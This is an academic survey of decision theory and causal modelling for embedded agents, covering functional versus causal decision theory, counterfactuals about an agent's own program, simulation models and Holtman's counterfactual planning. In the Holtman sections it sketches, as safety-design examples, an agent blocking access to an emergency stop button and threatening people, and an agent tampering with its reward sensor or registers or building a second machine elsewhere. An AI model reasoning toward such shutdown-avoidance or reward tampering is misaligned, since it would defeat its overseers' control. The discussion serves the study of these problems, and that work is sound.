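In the late 1960s, researchers tried to solve all kinds of problems with general theorem provers. The results were disappointing because the number of possible steps grew at least exponentially with the number of formulas describing a problem.

Moore blames the way the provers used their axioms. Take the rule that x is less than y if x + 1 is less than y. A prover that works backwards from the goal "12 is less than 10" will try to show that 13 is less than 10, then that 14 is, and so on forever. If it works forwards from "3 is less than 10", it derives that 2, 1 and 0 are also less than 10, and stops. For other rules, working backwards is better. Moore also gives three definitions of "above" for stacks of blocks that are equivalent for any finite stack but lead a prover to behave quite differently. He concludes that logic is usable if a program also has information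 about how to use each axiom. If an agent's search is limited, the way its axioms are written may therefore determine which consequences of an action it finds in time.

Drew McDermott, who had worked on deductive systems himself, went further in 1987 and argued that deduction is only a small part of the reasoning an intelligent program needs. A mechanic who concludes from a silent engine that the battery is flat hasn't deduced it, since a faulty starter would also explain the silence. This criticism applies more to how an agent forms its picture of the world than to how it works out the consequences of an action. Once the driver has its equations and knows that the road is wet, it can deduce the payoff of 4 for the direct road.

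In *Model Checking vs. Theorem Proving*, Halpern and Vardi (1991) propose representing an agent's knowledge by a model and checking whether a sentence is true in it, instead of trying to prove the sentence from axioms. No procedure can determine for every sentence of first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", whether it follows from given axioms, but checking such a sentence in a given finite model always finishes, because at worst one goes through all the objects. With an acyclic causal model, the agent only has to solve the equations in order.

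Model checking has had practical success in the design of computer chips. Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis won the 2007 Turing Award for their work on it. Introducing their award lecture, Moshe Vardi wrote that it often enables engineers in the electronics industry to design complex systems with considerable assurance that their initial designs are correct. The method has a bottleneck, because each additional bit of memory in a chip doubles the number of possible states.

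McAllester applied the idea to agents. His main technical result is an algorithm that takes a robot's control program and a model of its world, both written in a high-level programming language, and computes the robot's exact long-run average reward. A designer can compare two control programs by running the algorithm on each, without proving anything about what would happen if the robot behaved differently. But the control program and the world model must both be complete enough to run, so whoever writes the world model has to supply an answer or a probability wherever a theory could have left a question open.

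## When the agent's own program is part of the model

McAllester's designer can change a robot's control program and leave the model of its world alone. An embedded agent doesn't have that separation, since other machines in its world may run its program too, and a predictor may use a copy to forecast what it will do. To work out what would happen if the agent took a different action, we have to decide what exactly to replace. There are at least four answers:

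- Replace the output at one place. The agent's own machine outputs a different action, and everything else that runs the program carries on as before.
- Replace the output wherever the program runs. Copies and accurate predictions change along with the agent's action.
- Suppose different source code. The agent has another program, which really does output the other action.
- Suppose nothing contrary to fact. The agent compares the possibilities that it can't yet rule out, and chooses before it has worked out what its program will output.

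### Two machines with one program

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent plays against an exact copy of itself. Two machines in separate rooms run the same program on the same input, and each of them either cooperates (C) or defects (D). The agent's payoffs are:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 5 | 1 |

A causal model of the game needs a variable F for the program's output, A for the agent's move, B for the twin's move and U for the agent's payoff. Suppose that the program in fact defects:

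- F := D
- A := F
- B := F
- U := the payoff in the table for A and B

We can replace the output at one place by intervening on A, or replace it on both machines by intervening on F:

| Intervention | Agent's move | Twin's move | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| do(A=C) | C | D | 0 |
| do(A=D) | D | D | 1 |
| do(F=C) | C | C | 3 |
| do(F=D) | D | D | 1 |

An agent that intervenes on A compares a payoff of 0 for cooperating with 1 for defecting, so it defects, while an agent that intervenes on F compares 3 with 1 and cooperates. As in the earlier game against a copy, the two agents still choose differently when the twin's move is uncertain. If the twin cooperates with probability q, the agent that intervenes on A expects 3q from cooperating and 1 + 4q from defecting, so it defects whatever q is.

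The interventions do(A=C) and do(F=C) each replace one equation and leave the others alone, so they fit the definition of an intervention equally well. Intervening on A and intervening on F also both give the correct payoff of 1 for defecting, which is what the agent actually does. They give different payoffs only for cooperating, so the agent can play the game many times without finding out which payoff was right.

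Experiments on the machines don't settle the question either. If an engineer cuts the agent's output wire and sends a C instead, the twin still defects, but if she installs a different program on both machines before the game, both moves change. The model predicts both results correctly but leaves open whether choosing an action is more like changing the signal on the wire or changing what the program outputs. McCarthy and Hayes faced the same question when they asked where to cut a person off from the rest of the world.

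To take its twin into account, an agent needs a variable for the program's output, separate from either machine's move. A model that leaves F out and sets B := A gives do(A=C) a payoff of 3, which favors cooperation, but it also falsely implies that the engineer's signal would make the twin cooperate.

### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, argue for intervening on F. In their theory, FDT for short, an agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function, and asks which output of that function would lead to the best outcome. They define it alongside causal decision theory (CDT), with V for the value of the outcome, P for the agent's probabilities, G for its graph of what depends on what, and x for what it has observed:

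- CDT: arg max E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x)
- FDT: arg max E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

In the second formula, FDT(P, G, x) names a variable in the agent's model that stands for the output of this very calculation. The agent can include the variable without knowing its value, and quining lets the model refer to itself.

In Newcomb's problem, suppose that the predictor is right 99% of the time. Under CDT, the probability p that the second box contains the million doesn't depend on the act. Taking only that box is worth 1,000,000p dollars, and taking both is worth 1,000 dollars more. Under FDT, the prediction depends on the same variable as the act:

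- One box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

The FDT agent takes one box, even if it is almost certain in advance that it will do so and that the million is therefore probably there. When it considers taking both, it replaces the output of its program in its model, and the prediction changes too.

FDT doesn't treat every correlation in this way. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a lesion that makes people like smoking and also, in 99% of cases, gives them a fatal cancer. Smoking is harmless, and the agent would enjoy it. If the agent conditions on smoking, it becomes more confident that it has the lesion, so it refrains. Under FDT it smokes, because the lesion doesn't run or model the agent's program, and the program's output doesn't affect whether the lesion is there. Similarly, if two calculators of different design both happen to be pink, painting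 one green doesn't change the other's color, even though both will show 7336 for 6288 + 1048 because they compute the same function.

The formulas also treat observations differently. A CDT agent updates its beliefs on x. An FDT agent uses x to select which variable to intervene on, since its program has an output for every possible observation. This matters in a case of Derek Parfit's, in which a driver finds somebody dying in the desert and will take him to town only if he is going to pay her 1,000 dollars there. She detects lies with 99% accuracy, and dying would be as bad for him as losing a million dollars. Once he is in town, paying gains him nothing, so under CDT he wouldn't pay. The driver can foresee this and will probably leave him behind. Under FDT, he intervenes on what his program outputs on arriving in town, and the driver's forecast in the desert depends on that output:

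- Pay: 0.99 × (−1,000) + 0.01 × (−1,000,000) = −10,990
- Refuse: 0.99 × (−1,000,000) = −990,000

He pays, even though he is already safe when the time comes.

James Joyce and other causal decision theorists reply that problems like Newcomb's reward irrational people, so the fact that FDT agents get rich in them proves nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a problem can be unfair in this way, for example if a predictor rewards only agents who pick whichever action comes first in the alphabet. But they consider Newcomb's problem fair because its predictor responds only to what the agent will do, not to how it decides.

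I think this reply doesn't resolve the main disagreement. Twins that get 3 have a different program from twins that get 1, so a cooperating program is the better one to have. A causal decision theorist can accept this and still hold that a machine already in its room gets more by defecting, whatever its twin is doing. The argument from payoffs is decisive only for someone who already thinks that choosing an action amounts to choosing the program's output.

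### Drawing a graph over mathematical facts

The FDT formula takes the graph G as an input. Pearl explained how to infer the arrows of a causal graph from observation and experiment, but Yudkowsky and Soares had no such method for the dependence of one mathematical fact on another. They called this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory and weren't sure that Pearl's framework could accommodate a solution. They had also considered an operation that supposes a mathematical sentence to be true and updates everything else, for instance to find how likely the Riemann hypothesis would be if the twin prime conjecture were false. They didn't know how to define it, so they ask for a graph instead.

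They are optimistic because mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be contradictory, and because people notice when somebody is predicting them. This seems fair for an agent that hasn't yet worked out what its program outputs, but it is less reassuring for one that has, because mathematicians stop exploring what would follow from a conjecture once they have a short refutation of it.

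With an exact copy, the graph is easy to draw: one node for the program's output, and an arrow from it to each machine. Inexact copies are much harder. Suppose the agent gives probability r to the other machine's move depending on F exactly as its own does. Otherwise, the other machine cooperates with probability q regardless of F. Then the values under do(F=C) and do(F=D) are

- cooperate: 3r + 3q(1 − r)
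- defect: r + (1 + 4q)(1 − r)

If q is 0, cooperating is better when r is above one third. If q is 1, r has to be above one half. So the agent needs at least a rough value for r. But suppose it is playing against a program that shares nine tenths of its text, and it can read both programs in full. It can work out what each program actually outputs, but it can't read anywhere how the other program's output would differ if the agent's own output were different.

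We can't answer this by putting two programs under one node whenever their outputs are provably equal. If the agent's program defects, a theory that contains both its text and the one-line program "return D" proves that their outputs are equal, just as it would for a real copy of the agent. The agent would then have to conclude that the one-line program would cooperate if the agent did. The graph has to distinguish the one-line program from a real copy, which goes through the same reasoning as the agent.

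### Two nodes for the same function

Instead of using a shared node, we could give each machine its own node for the value of the function, F1 for the agent and F2 for the twin, and intervene on F1 alone. Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock (2023), in *Causal Models with Constraints*, explain what goes wrong when variables have a connection that isn't causal. A doctor can't set a patient's "bad" cholesterol to 120, the "good" to 70 and the total of the two to 180, because 120 and 70 add up to 190. An ordinary causal model can't express this restriction, since it lets us set all its variables at once to any values.

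They therefore add constraints that exclude some combinations of values. In one of their examples, a model contains the temperature in Celsius, TC, and in Fahrenheit, TF, with the constraint TF = 1.8 × TC + 32. The weather determines TC, which is 35, and a vulnerable patient suffers heatstroke if TC is at least 40. Suppose we set TF to 104, which is 40 degrees Celsius. The equation for TC still gives 35, so the constraint fails and the model has no solution. Every conditional about that intervention is then vacuously true, including "if it were 104 degrees Fahrenheit, the patient would be fine".

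Their remedy is to disconnect TC, which means deleting its equation without putting a constant in its place. The constraint then makes TC equal to 40, and the patient suffers heatstroke.

The twins' nodes behave in the same way if both stand for the value of one function on one input. The nodes are then subject to the constraint F1 = F2, and each has an equation that gives D. Under do(F1=C), the equation for F2 still gives D, which violates the constraint, so the model has no solution. "If the agent cooperated, it would get 0" and "if the agent cooperated, it would get 1,000" are then both true, which is the same defect that the material conditional has. If we also remove the equation for F2, the constraint gives F2 = C and the payoff is 3.

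A defector can avoid the contradiction by saying that F1 and F2 stand for physical events inside the two machines. These events can differ if one machine malfunctions, so no constraint links them. Setting F1 alone then gives a payoff of 0. The two sides are therefore using different variables, and each is intervening correctly on its own variables.

Constraints also help explain why inexact copies are difficult. If we set a patient's total cholesterol without saying which kind changes, many combinations fit the new total, and Beckers and colleagues call the intervention ambiguous, a term they take from Spirtes and Scheines. Now suppose that the agent's program computes two scores, S1 and S2, each of which is 0 or 1, and cooperates if their total is at least 1. The other player's program computes only S1 and cooperates if it is 1. Both scores are in fact 0, so both players defect. There are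 two ways to raise the total to 1:

| Score we disconnect | Scores afterwards | Other player's move | Payoff of cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | S1 = 1, S2 = 0 | C | 3 |
| S2 | S1 = 0, S2 = 1 | D | 0 |

Defecting is worth 1, so the agent should cooperate in the first row and defect in the second. "Suppose my program cooperated" doesn't determine which row to use. The formalism shows this ambiguity, but whoever performs the intervention has to choose the row.

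### Using only present uncertainty

Intervening on F supposes that a program returns something it doesn't return, and as discussed earlier, it is hard to say what follows from an impossible antecedent. Jessica Taylor argued that we should stop trying to work this out. In her example, a robot learns that its source code is A and then takes action X, though it felt that it could have taken Y. Later it runs A on the same observations and gets X. To still say that it could have taken Y, it needs a world in which A returns Y, and there is no such world.

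A reader objected that people consider hypothetical cases all the time, and that no contradiction arises if they keep the hypothesis apart from what they believe about the real world. Taylor replied that the contradiction is inside the hypothesis, because anyone who supposes that A returns Y can still compute, within that supposition, that A returns X.

The first of her two alternatives is to deny that there is any fact about what would have happened. There is only what the robot actually does and sees. While it is deciding, the robot doesn't know which action it will take, so several are possible from its point of view. It can use material conditionals to find what each possible action guarantees, and take the one with the best guarantee.

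In the twin prisoner's dilemma, this works as it did for the proof-based agent facing a copy. Only mutual cooperation, worth 3, and mutual defection, worth 1, remain possible, so the agent cooperates. It reaches the same result as under do(F=C) without replacing anything or needing a graph.

The conditionals are informative only while the reasoner is uncertain what the agent will do. Once the agent has worked out that it cooperates, every conditional about defecting is vacuously true. An onlooker with a faster computer may work this out before the agent has even chosen. Taylor saw this as the main drawback of the view, because it makes it difficult for one agent to judge whether another chose well. It must also make it difficult for an agent to learn from its own past mistakes, and McCarthy and Hayes thought a program needed counterfactuals for that purpose. If the agent becomes sure of its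 action too early, the argument from Löb's theorem can also make a spurious conditional come true.

Demski thought that conditional probabilities would suit the view better than material conditionals, but that an agent computing them by the ratio formula still wouldn't cross the bridge in the Troll Bridge problem. He believed an agent could avoid both this problem and the five-and-ten problem by treating conditional probability as basic, as Hájek recommends. He didn't prove this in the exchange.

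He also doubted that Taylor could treat the agent as a function from observations to actions while denying that there are facts about actions the agent didn't take. Suppose that a coin has landed heads, and that the agent's reward depends on a forecast of whether it would have paid on tails. The statement "A(tails) = pay" can be true or false even though the coin landed heads, so it looks like the sort of fact she rejects. Taylor answered that it is an ordinary fact about what the code returns for a certain input. I find this convincing, since anyone can run the code on that input. But it helps only with observations the agent didn't make, because running the code on the observation it did make always returns the action it took.

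### Supposing different source code

Taylor's other proposal, which she had come to prefer, keeps counterfactuals but changes the program along with the action. A policy is a function that gives an action for every possible history of observations. Each program implements only one policy. So if the robot had taken Y after reading that its code was A, it would have had a different policy and therefore a different program, say B. But then it wouldn't have read that its code was A. She thought the original question was mistaken because it changed the action and kept the code.

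This supposition describes a world that could have existed, so it doesn't require reasoning about an impossible program. It also deals with the spurious proofs, because a proof that A outputs X doesn't establish what would happen if the robot had code B. The robot can therefore still evaluate Y, and Taylor concluded that it doesn't need the chicken rule. The drawback is that what the robot sees early on, when it reads its code, depends on what it would do later, whereas most models of decisions assume that observations depend only on earlier actions.

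A reader pointed out that many programs would output Y, and that the proposal doesn't determine which of them to suppose. Taylor agreed. She thought that it often makes no difference, but with a twin it does. Suppose again that both machines in fact defect:

| How the agent came to have a cooperating program | Twin's move | Payoff of cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| The programmers wrote another program and installed it on both machines | C | 3 |
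| Somebody altered the program on the agent's machine only | D | 0 |

Yudkowsky and Soares had considered a similar variant of their own theory, in which the agent asks what would happen if it used a different decision function. They rejected it because the agent would still have to work out what would happen if its actual function had a different output. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has studied the agent's actual function, so for the prediction to match the supposed action, the agent has to imagine that the predictor also treats that function as if it behaved like the new one.

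Demski's main objection was that a different program requires a different history. If the code had been B, the programmers would have written B, so something about them would have been different. Taylor accepted this, and said that the differences would eventually trace back to different initial conditions, laws of physics or random events, or to a different location in the world. This reasoning is called backtracking, and Demski showed how it could mislead an agent that repeatedly faces the same choice.

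In his example, going left has always given a reward of 10, and going right gives 5. The agent has learned to go left. To evaluate going right, it has to imagine a program that goes right despite this experience. The most probable universe containing such a program may be very different from ours, and the reward for going right might be 100 there. The agent would then go right and get 5.

Demski then imagined a series of programs with built-in exceptions. Program N goes right if at least N turns have passed and it has gone right on at most 1/N of them. If a tenth of the worlds that contain such programs are far better than the real one, one of roughly the first ten programs is probably in one of those better worlds. Once the agent's share of right turns falls to about a tenth, the agent is behaving like that program, so going right looks attractive again. The agent could never learn to go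 left more than about 90% of the time, and its average payoff would be 9.5 instead of 10. Demski said he was reasoning loosely here. Taylor hadn't specified a decision procedure, so nobody could check whether one would behave this way.

Taylor replied that keeping the code fixed is even stranger, because we then have to suppose that a program for maximising payoffs correctly computes that right is better when it obviously isn't. She thought it easier to imagine that the agent has other goals, or that it isn't a maximiser at all. She conceded that her proposal has much in common with conditioning on the action in the smoking case, because both treat an action as a sign of what sort of agent one is. Demski found the idea more plausible after the exchange, but still expected it to fail in the way he had described. Taylor didn't regard it as a finished theory. She argued that logical contradiction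 is an obstacle to any complete theory of programs with impossible outputs, and that a theory of different programs faces no comparable obstacle.

Another reader suggested the smallest possible change, a program A′ that is exactly like A except that it returns Y in this one situation. Taylor accepted this as one version of her proposal. It keeps the agent from imagining very different universes, but the payoff of cooperating is 0 if we add the exception only to the agent's copy and 3 if we add it to both copies. Troll Bridge might also be a problem, since a troll could count a special case in the code as a bad reason for crossing.

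### Holding a variable fixed while a program runs

All these proposals treat a program as something that has an output, but a program also has steps, and we can intervene while it runs. *On the Conditional Logic of Simulation Models* (Ibeling and Icard, 2018) uses arbitrary programs in place of structural equations. To intervene, we set a variable to the chosen value at the start, then run the program while ignoring every instruction that would change that variable. A conditional "if X were x, then Y" is true if Y holds at the end of every run that halts.

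Composition, the rule that setting a variable to the value it would have anyway changes nothing else, fails here. In Ibeling and Icard's example, Bea and Cam would each like to help their neighbour Alf if he were in trouble, unless the other is already going. If Alf were in trouble, each would see that the other hadn't set out and start to get ready without looking again, so both would go. But if Alf were in trouble and Bea were going from the start, Cam would see her and stay at home.

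The failure can spoil an agent's forecast for the very action that it takes. Consider a program in which the agent's action A starts at 0:

1. M := A
2. A := 1
3. If M = 0, then U := 10. Otherwise U := 0.

If nobody interferes, M records a 0, the agent takes action 1, and the payoff is 10. If we hold A at 1 from the start, M records a 1 and the payoff is 0. An agent that evaluated its options this way would expect a payoff of 0 from action 1, although it actually takes action 1 and gets 10.

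We can repair the example by using one variable for A before the second line and another for A after it, and setting only the later one. Ibeling and Icard agree that adding times to the variables would block their example, but they don't want to require it everywhere, because people often use programs whose inner workings they don't understand. An image generator might draw clouds and a blue sky when asked for a cityscape, but leave out the clouds when asked for a cityscape with a blue sky. A weak logic is an advantage for describing such a program, but the times seem worth adding for an agent choosing an action.

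Which other principles hold depends on the kind of program:

| Principle | Where it holds |
|---|---|
| After we set X to x, X is x | All programs |
| If one finished run has a result, every finished run has it | Deterministic programs |
| If every finished run has a result, at least one finished run has it | Programs that always halt |
| Composition | Fails even for some deterministic programs that always halt |

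The third principle needs stating because a program may never halt under some intervention. There are then no finished runs, so every conditional about that intervention is true, as it was for circular equations without a solution.

This is a risk for agents that simulate each other. Suppose each twin evaluates a move by simulating both machines, holding its own move fixed but letting the other machine's program run. The agent's simulation has to run the twin's program, which starts a simulation that has to run the agent's program, and so on without end. "If the agent cooperated, it would get 0" and "if the agent cooperated, it would get 1,000" are then both true. Holding both moves fixed removes the regress, which is a practical reason to replace the output wherever the program runs. A time limit would also remove it, but the forecast would then depend on what the programs do when time runs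 out. Ibeling and Icard prove that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it would halt with a given result under a given intervention, so the agent can't always find out beforehand whether it faces this problem.

Their proofs also rely on programs that detect interventions. Such a program tries to flip one of its variables and checks whether the value has changed. If it hasn't, somebody is holding the variable fixed, and the program can then do something it would never do otherwise. Intervening on such a program shows how it behaves under interference, which may be a poor guide to how it behaves when it makes a choice.

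Many programs that people use as models also involve chance. Ibeling (2018), in *Causal Modeling with Probabilistic Simulation Models*, extends the logic to these programs, and Tavares and colleagues designed a programming language for them, Omega_C. *MultiVerse* (2019), which presents a rival system, describes Omega_C as a language for inference in counterfactual generative models, with its own syntax and semantics. (A generative model is a program that produces possible cases at random.) According to *Simulation Intelligence* (2021), extensions of the Omega language are meant to answer counterfactual questions with a version of Pearl's do-operator. A program of this kind can combine evidence with an intervention to answer questions of the form "given that X is true, what if Y were the case?" The driver asked a question of this form after seeing the wet road, but here the model can be any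 program that the language can express.

*On Open-Universe Causal Reasoning* (Ibeling and Icard, 2019) identifies a class of programs that behave like structural causal models. These programs write each variable only once, give every variable a value under every computable intervention, and satisfy composition. Their variables can also be assigned times so that influence runs only from earlier to later ones. Every such program is equivalent to a system of computable structural equations, and vice versa.

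The equivalence covers models with infinitely many variables. For example, if an unknown number of aircraft produce blips on a radar screen, a single program can compute what we would have seen with five more aircraft, without fixing the number of variables in advance. But Ibeling and Icard note that for rich programs there may be no general procedure for determining whether one variable influences another. An agent could therefore have the complete text of its world's program and still have no sure way of working out which arrows belong in the causal graph.

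## Where the agent's causal model comes from

In the examples so far, somebody outside the problem wrote the causal model and gave the action its own variable. The main objection to interventions is that this skips the hard part, which is separating the agent from the rest of the world.

Demski and Garrabrant raise this objection against their own five-and-ten example. They could consider a different agent in place of the one that took the 5 because the world in their example has what they called a "hole for the agent", and a world with such a hole is already a function from actions to payoffs.

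Even an agent that learns everything else about its world may start with this hole in its causal model. Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its observations, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Nobody has to draw a causal graph for it. But each environment is a program that takes the agent's actions as input, so none of them models how those actions are chosen. AIXI also isn't computable, so none of these environments can contain it.

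One response is that agents invent their counterfactuals and that there are no correct ones. Demski and Garrabrant don't think this settles the question, because intelligent agents do something when they make decisions in the real world, and calling it subjective doesn't explain what it is.

### A model as an instruction to builders

The objection doesn't apply to the way *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) uses causal models. Holtman gives the example of a game in which a player throws two dice and adds up the numbers. If a player throws two ones and records a score of 12, this refutes a model meant as a theory of what happens in the game, but if the model is a specification of the game, the player has made a mistake. Pearl uses causal models mainly as theories, whereas Holtman uses them to specify agents that somebody might build. The line between the agent and its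 world is then part of the specification, and the builders have to implement it.

The agent's program runs on a compute core, which receives signals from sensors and sends signals to motors. The sensors and motors count as part of the environment. Holtman describes the agent with two models. The learning world represents the machine in its actual environment. The planning world is a model that the core builds at every time step in order to choose an action. One time step goes like this:

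1. The core receives the current state of the environment, s.
2. It adds an entry to its record o, consisting of the previous state, the action it took there and the state that followed.
3. A learning system turns the record into a prediction function L. For any states s and s′ and any action a, L(s′, s, a) estimates the probability that the environment moves from s to s′ if the core outputs a.
4. The core builds a planning world that starts in s. There, L determines what follows each action, and a reward function R scores the results. No equation determines the actions, so the core can compare different policies, which here give an action for each state.
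5. The core finds the policy with the highest expected total reward, or a reasonably good one if the exact calculation would take too long. It outputs the action that this policy gives for s.

In the learning world, this whole procedure determines the agent's action. The planning world omits the procedure, which has the same effect as an intervention. But nobody has to find the agent's equation in a finished model of the world and remove it, because the core never includes it.

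The core could also use a second learning system to build a function M from the record that predicts the agent's own behaviour, since each entry pairs a state with the action the agent took in it. Holtman allows for this but never uses M to build a planning world. Such a driver might predict that it will take the detour on a wet day, but it would not use that prediction to work out what the direct road is like.

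Like Dmytry's proposal to treat A() as an unknown number, this blocks the five-and-ten argument. It also has the same drawback, which is that a planner with an accurate L doesn't expect a copy's move to change along with its own.

Holtman deliberately makes the planning world inaccurate to create safety mechanisms, such as an emergency stop button. In the real world, pressing the button makes the core output a null action from then on, but in the planning world it has no effect on what the agent can do next. The agent therefore wrongly predicts what will happen after somebody presses the button, so it has no direct incentive to protect itself from the button. It may still have an indirect one. A machine designed to make paperclips might plan to threaten people into helping it, and expect the threat to work better if it first blocks access to the button.

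### What the record leaves open

The design depends on L being right about actions that the agent doesn't take. If the driver has always followed its habit, at least two prediction functions fit every entry in its record:

| | Dry, direct | Dry, detour | Wet, direct | Wet, detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the action | 10 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Ignores the action | 10 | 10 | 8 | 8 |

The function in the bottom row predicts the payoff from the weather alone. On a wet day it gives both roads a payoff of 8, so the driver has no reason to prefer the detour.

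Holtman describes how a more capable learner could end up with a function like this. Real sensors show only part of the environment, so the learning system has to infer the rest. It may also infer the core, for instance after the agent has read its own design documents on the internet. In the resulting model, the simulated core controls the motors, so the forecast unintentionally depends on the agent's program again, and the action the planner is testing makes no difference.

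Holtman excludes such functions by requiring L to be approximately right for every combination of state and action, including combinations that have never occurred. The record alone can't establish this, so the learning system also needs a preference for simpler functions, and random exploration helps. In the driver's case, simplicity alone favours the wrong function, because a function of the weather is simpler than a function of the weather and the action. A single exploratory trip on the direct road on a wet day would have a payoff of 4, which would rule that function out.

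Sometimes the action in question never occurs. Holtman also designs an oracle, a machine that answers questions about the future by displaying text on a screen. To prevent self-fulfilling prophecies, he has it predict what would happen if its users saw a blank screen. But the real users always see an answer, so the record contains no blank screens. An earlier design by Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke dealt with this by occasionally withholding the answer. Holtman suggests that the learning system could instead use occasions when people saw the answer to some other question, which told them as little about the present question as a blank screen would. The forecast then depends on the assumption that the two cases are alike, which doesn't come from the record.

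Demski and Garrabrant also point out that many guarantees for Bayesian learning assume that the true description of the world is among the learner's hypotheses. An embedded agent is smaller than its world, so it has no room for that description. It may still predict almost as well as its best hypothesis, but it can get the causal structure wrong.

### When the agent can reach its own hardware

Holtman's specification describes the machine accurately only while the core runs the program its builders installed. But the core is a physical object that the agent may be able to reach. The planning world is misleading because actions in it don't depend on any hardware, so an agent that considers wrecking its own processor will predict that it keeps acting afterwards.

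In one of his examples, a sensor counts the paperclips a machine produces and sends the number to the core's input registers. The agent's reward is the number in those registers. An agent with an accurate enough model can raise this number by making paperclips, by tampering with the sensor, or by writing a huge number into the registers. It is mostly indifferent to the hardware between its input and output registers, so it might destroy some of that hardware to get at the input. Even a 1% chance of success would make the plan attractive if the number were large enough.

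Holtman proposes to cap the reward for each time step at, say, 5,000, a high estimate of what the machine could produce without tampering. The cap limits the agent's total gain from tampering to some amount B. Burglar-alarm sensors monitor the core and the paperclip counter, and a detected intrusion reduces the agent's reward by β × B. If a tampering plan has a 99% chance of going undetected and β = 200, the plan is worth at most B − 0.01 × 200B = −B, so the agent does better by making paperclips.

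These measures work only if the agent's forecasts are accurate enough, and Holtman accepts that some risk always remains. Protecting the core also doesn't stop the agent from building a second, more powerful machine elsewhere.

His approach answers the objection well for a machine whose builders can enforce the boundary, but it doesn't explain how an agent like Emmy could find a boundary that nobody has built.

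### When an action counts as an intervention

A model with an action variable still needs a link to the world, because somebody has to decide which real events count as setting the variable. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, show that what looks like the natural way of deciding this is circular. We can follow their argument with a false model of the driver, in which the driver's choice determines the condition of the road:

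- A := U
- W := A

This reversed model fits the driver's record as well as the true model does. Both imply that on 30% of days the road is wet and the driver takes the detour, and that on the rest the road is dry and the driver takes the direct road.

Now an engineer forces the car onto the detour every day, and the road is still wet on only 30% of days. The true model predicts this for do(A=1), whereas the reversed model predicts a wet road every day. The experiment seems to refute the reversed model, but a defender of that model can reply that the engineer must also have interfered with how the road depends on the action, or the road would have been wet every day. On this view, she intervened on both A and W, and the reversed model correctly predicts the result.

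By the defender's standard, an action counts as a given intervention if it gives the chosen variables the right values or probabilities, leaves unchanged how each other variable depends on its causes, and creates no new dependencies. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that an action meets these conditions exactly when its results agree with the model's prediction for that intervention. Every model that fits the ordinary record therefore passes every test. Their models use probabilities instead of equations, but they think the point applies equally to structural causal models.

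They also prove that any standard is equivalent to this circular one if it meets four conditions:

- If the results of an action match those of a modelled intervention, the action counts as that intervention.
- No action counts as two interventions with different predicted results.
- Whether an action counts as a given intervention doesn't depend on which other interventions we include.
- An action that creates new dependencies between the variables doesn't count as an intervention.

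To make a model testable, we have to give up at least one of these. For example, we might interpret every action as an intervention on a single variable. The engineer's action then counts as do(A=1), and the reversed model fails. But this standard can also refute the true model. Suppose somebody floods the road every day and also forces the car onto the detour. This counts as do(A=1), for which the true model predicts a wet road on only 30% of days. The same action also counts as do(W=1), for which the true model's prediction is right.

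Another standard allows only interventions that cut variables off from their causes completely. It rules out any model that can explain an action only as a partial change in how some variable depends on its causes. It doesn't rule out the reversed model, because cutting both A and W off from their causes reproduces the engineer's result.

In a machine built to Holtman's specification, an event counts as do(A=a) if the core writes a to its output registers, whatever happens next. Because results alone don't make an event an intervention, a wrong forecast counts against the model. This definition doesn't work for an agent without fixed output registers, and it doesn't settle what counts as setting a more abstract variable. Jørgensen and colleagues give the example of a variable for whether a patient has had cataract surgery. Doctors can perform the operation at different times and with different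 equipment, so "set this variable to yes" doesn't describe a single physical process.

### Which variables an agent can set

Pearl's framework usually allows an intervention on every internal variable. The driver's model therefore gives a payoff for do(W=0), which dries the road, although the driver can't dry a road by choosing a route. The notation doesn't specify who can carry out an intervention or who is permitted to. An agent needs a separate list of its own options, and a high payoff for do(W=0) is no reason to add drying the road to it.

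The statistician Philip Dawid builds this restriction into his models by allowing interventions only on selected variables. Shpitser (2022), in *Comment on "Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality"*, calls such models partially causal. Researchers disagree about which variables qualify, but one common test is whether a randomised trial could conceivably assign the variable's value.

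Shpitser thinks the restriction is desirable and closer to how experts think, but it makes some calculations harder. Suppose we want to use records to find the effect of a drug on recovery. An unrecorded factor influences both who takes the drug and who recovers, and the drug works only by lowering blood pressure. The usual derivation assumes that somebody could also set blood pressure directly. Shpitser derives the effect without this assumption, but he doesn't think it's obvious how to do this for such problems in general. An agent choosing an action is in a similar position, since it needs values for its own actions but may not need interventions on anything else.

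Dawid's models also distinguish what somebody was going to do from what they do. For the driver, let A* be the road it is inclined to take, and let F be a switch that is either idle or set to one of the roads:

- A* := W
- A := A* if F is idle, and otherwise the road to which F is set

If the driver notices that it is inclined to take the detour, it can infer that the road is wet. It can then set F to the direct road and work out that the payoff would be 4. The inclination remains evidence about the weather even though the action no longer follows it. This is useful when someone else, such as a doctor or an engineer, controls the switch. But when the driver makes its own decision, its program also determines the setting of F, so the original objection applies to F as it did to A.

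### Whether a good chooser needs a causal model

The source of an agent's causal model would matter less if the agent could choose well without one. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can come from a loop of perception and action without any internal representation.

*Subjective Causality* (Halpern and Piermont, 2024) infers what a person thinks causes what from how she ranks interventions, such as do(A=0), taking the direct road, and conditional plans, such as "if the road is wet, do(A=1), and otherwise do(A=0)". Suppose the road is wet and she cares only about the payoff. She is indifferent between do(A=0) and do(A=0, W=1), which also makes the road wet, but she prefers do(A=0, W=0), which makes it dry. So she must expect the road to stay wet if she takes it. If she thought that taking the direct road dried it, she would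 be indifferent between do(A=0) and do(A=0, W=0).

The ranking has to satisfy five axioms:

- Cancellation: if two lists of plans prescribe the same interventions equally often in every state, she can't rank each plan on one list at least as high as its counterpart on the other and some of them higher.
- Model uniqueness: for each state of the background, she considers at most one complete state of the variables possible. She therefore has no doubts about the equations.
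- Definiteness: after any intervention, every other variable has some value.
- Centeredness: setting variables to the values they already have changes nothing.
- Recursivity: the influences that her ranking reveals don't form a cycle.

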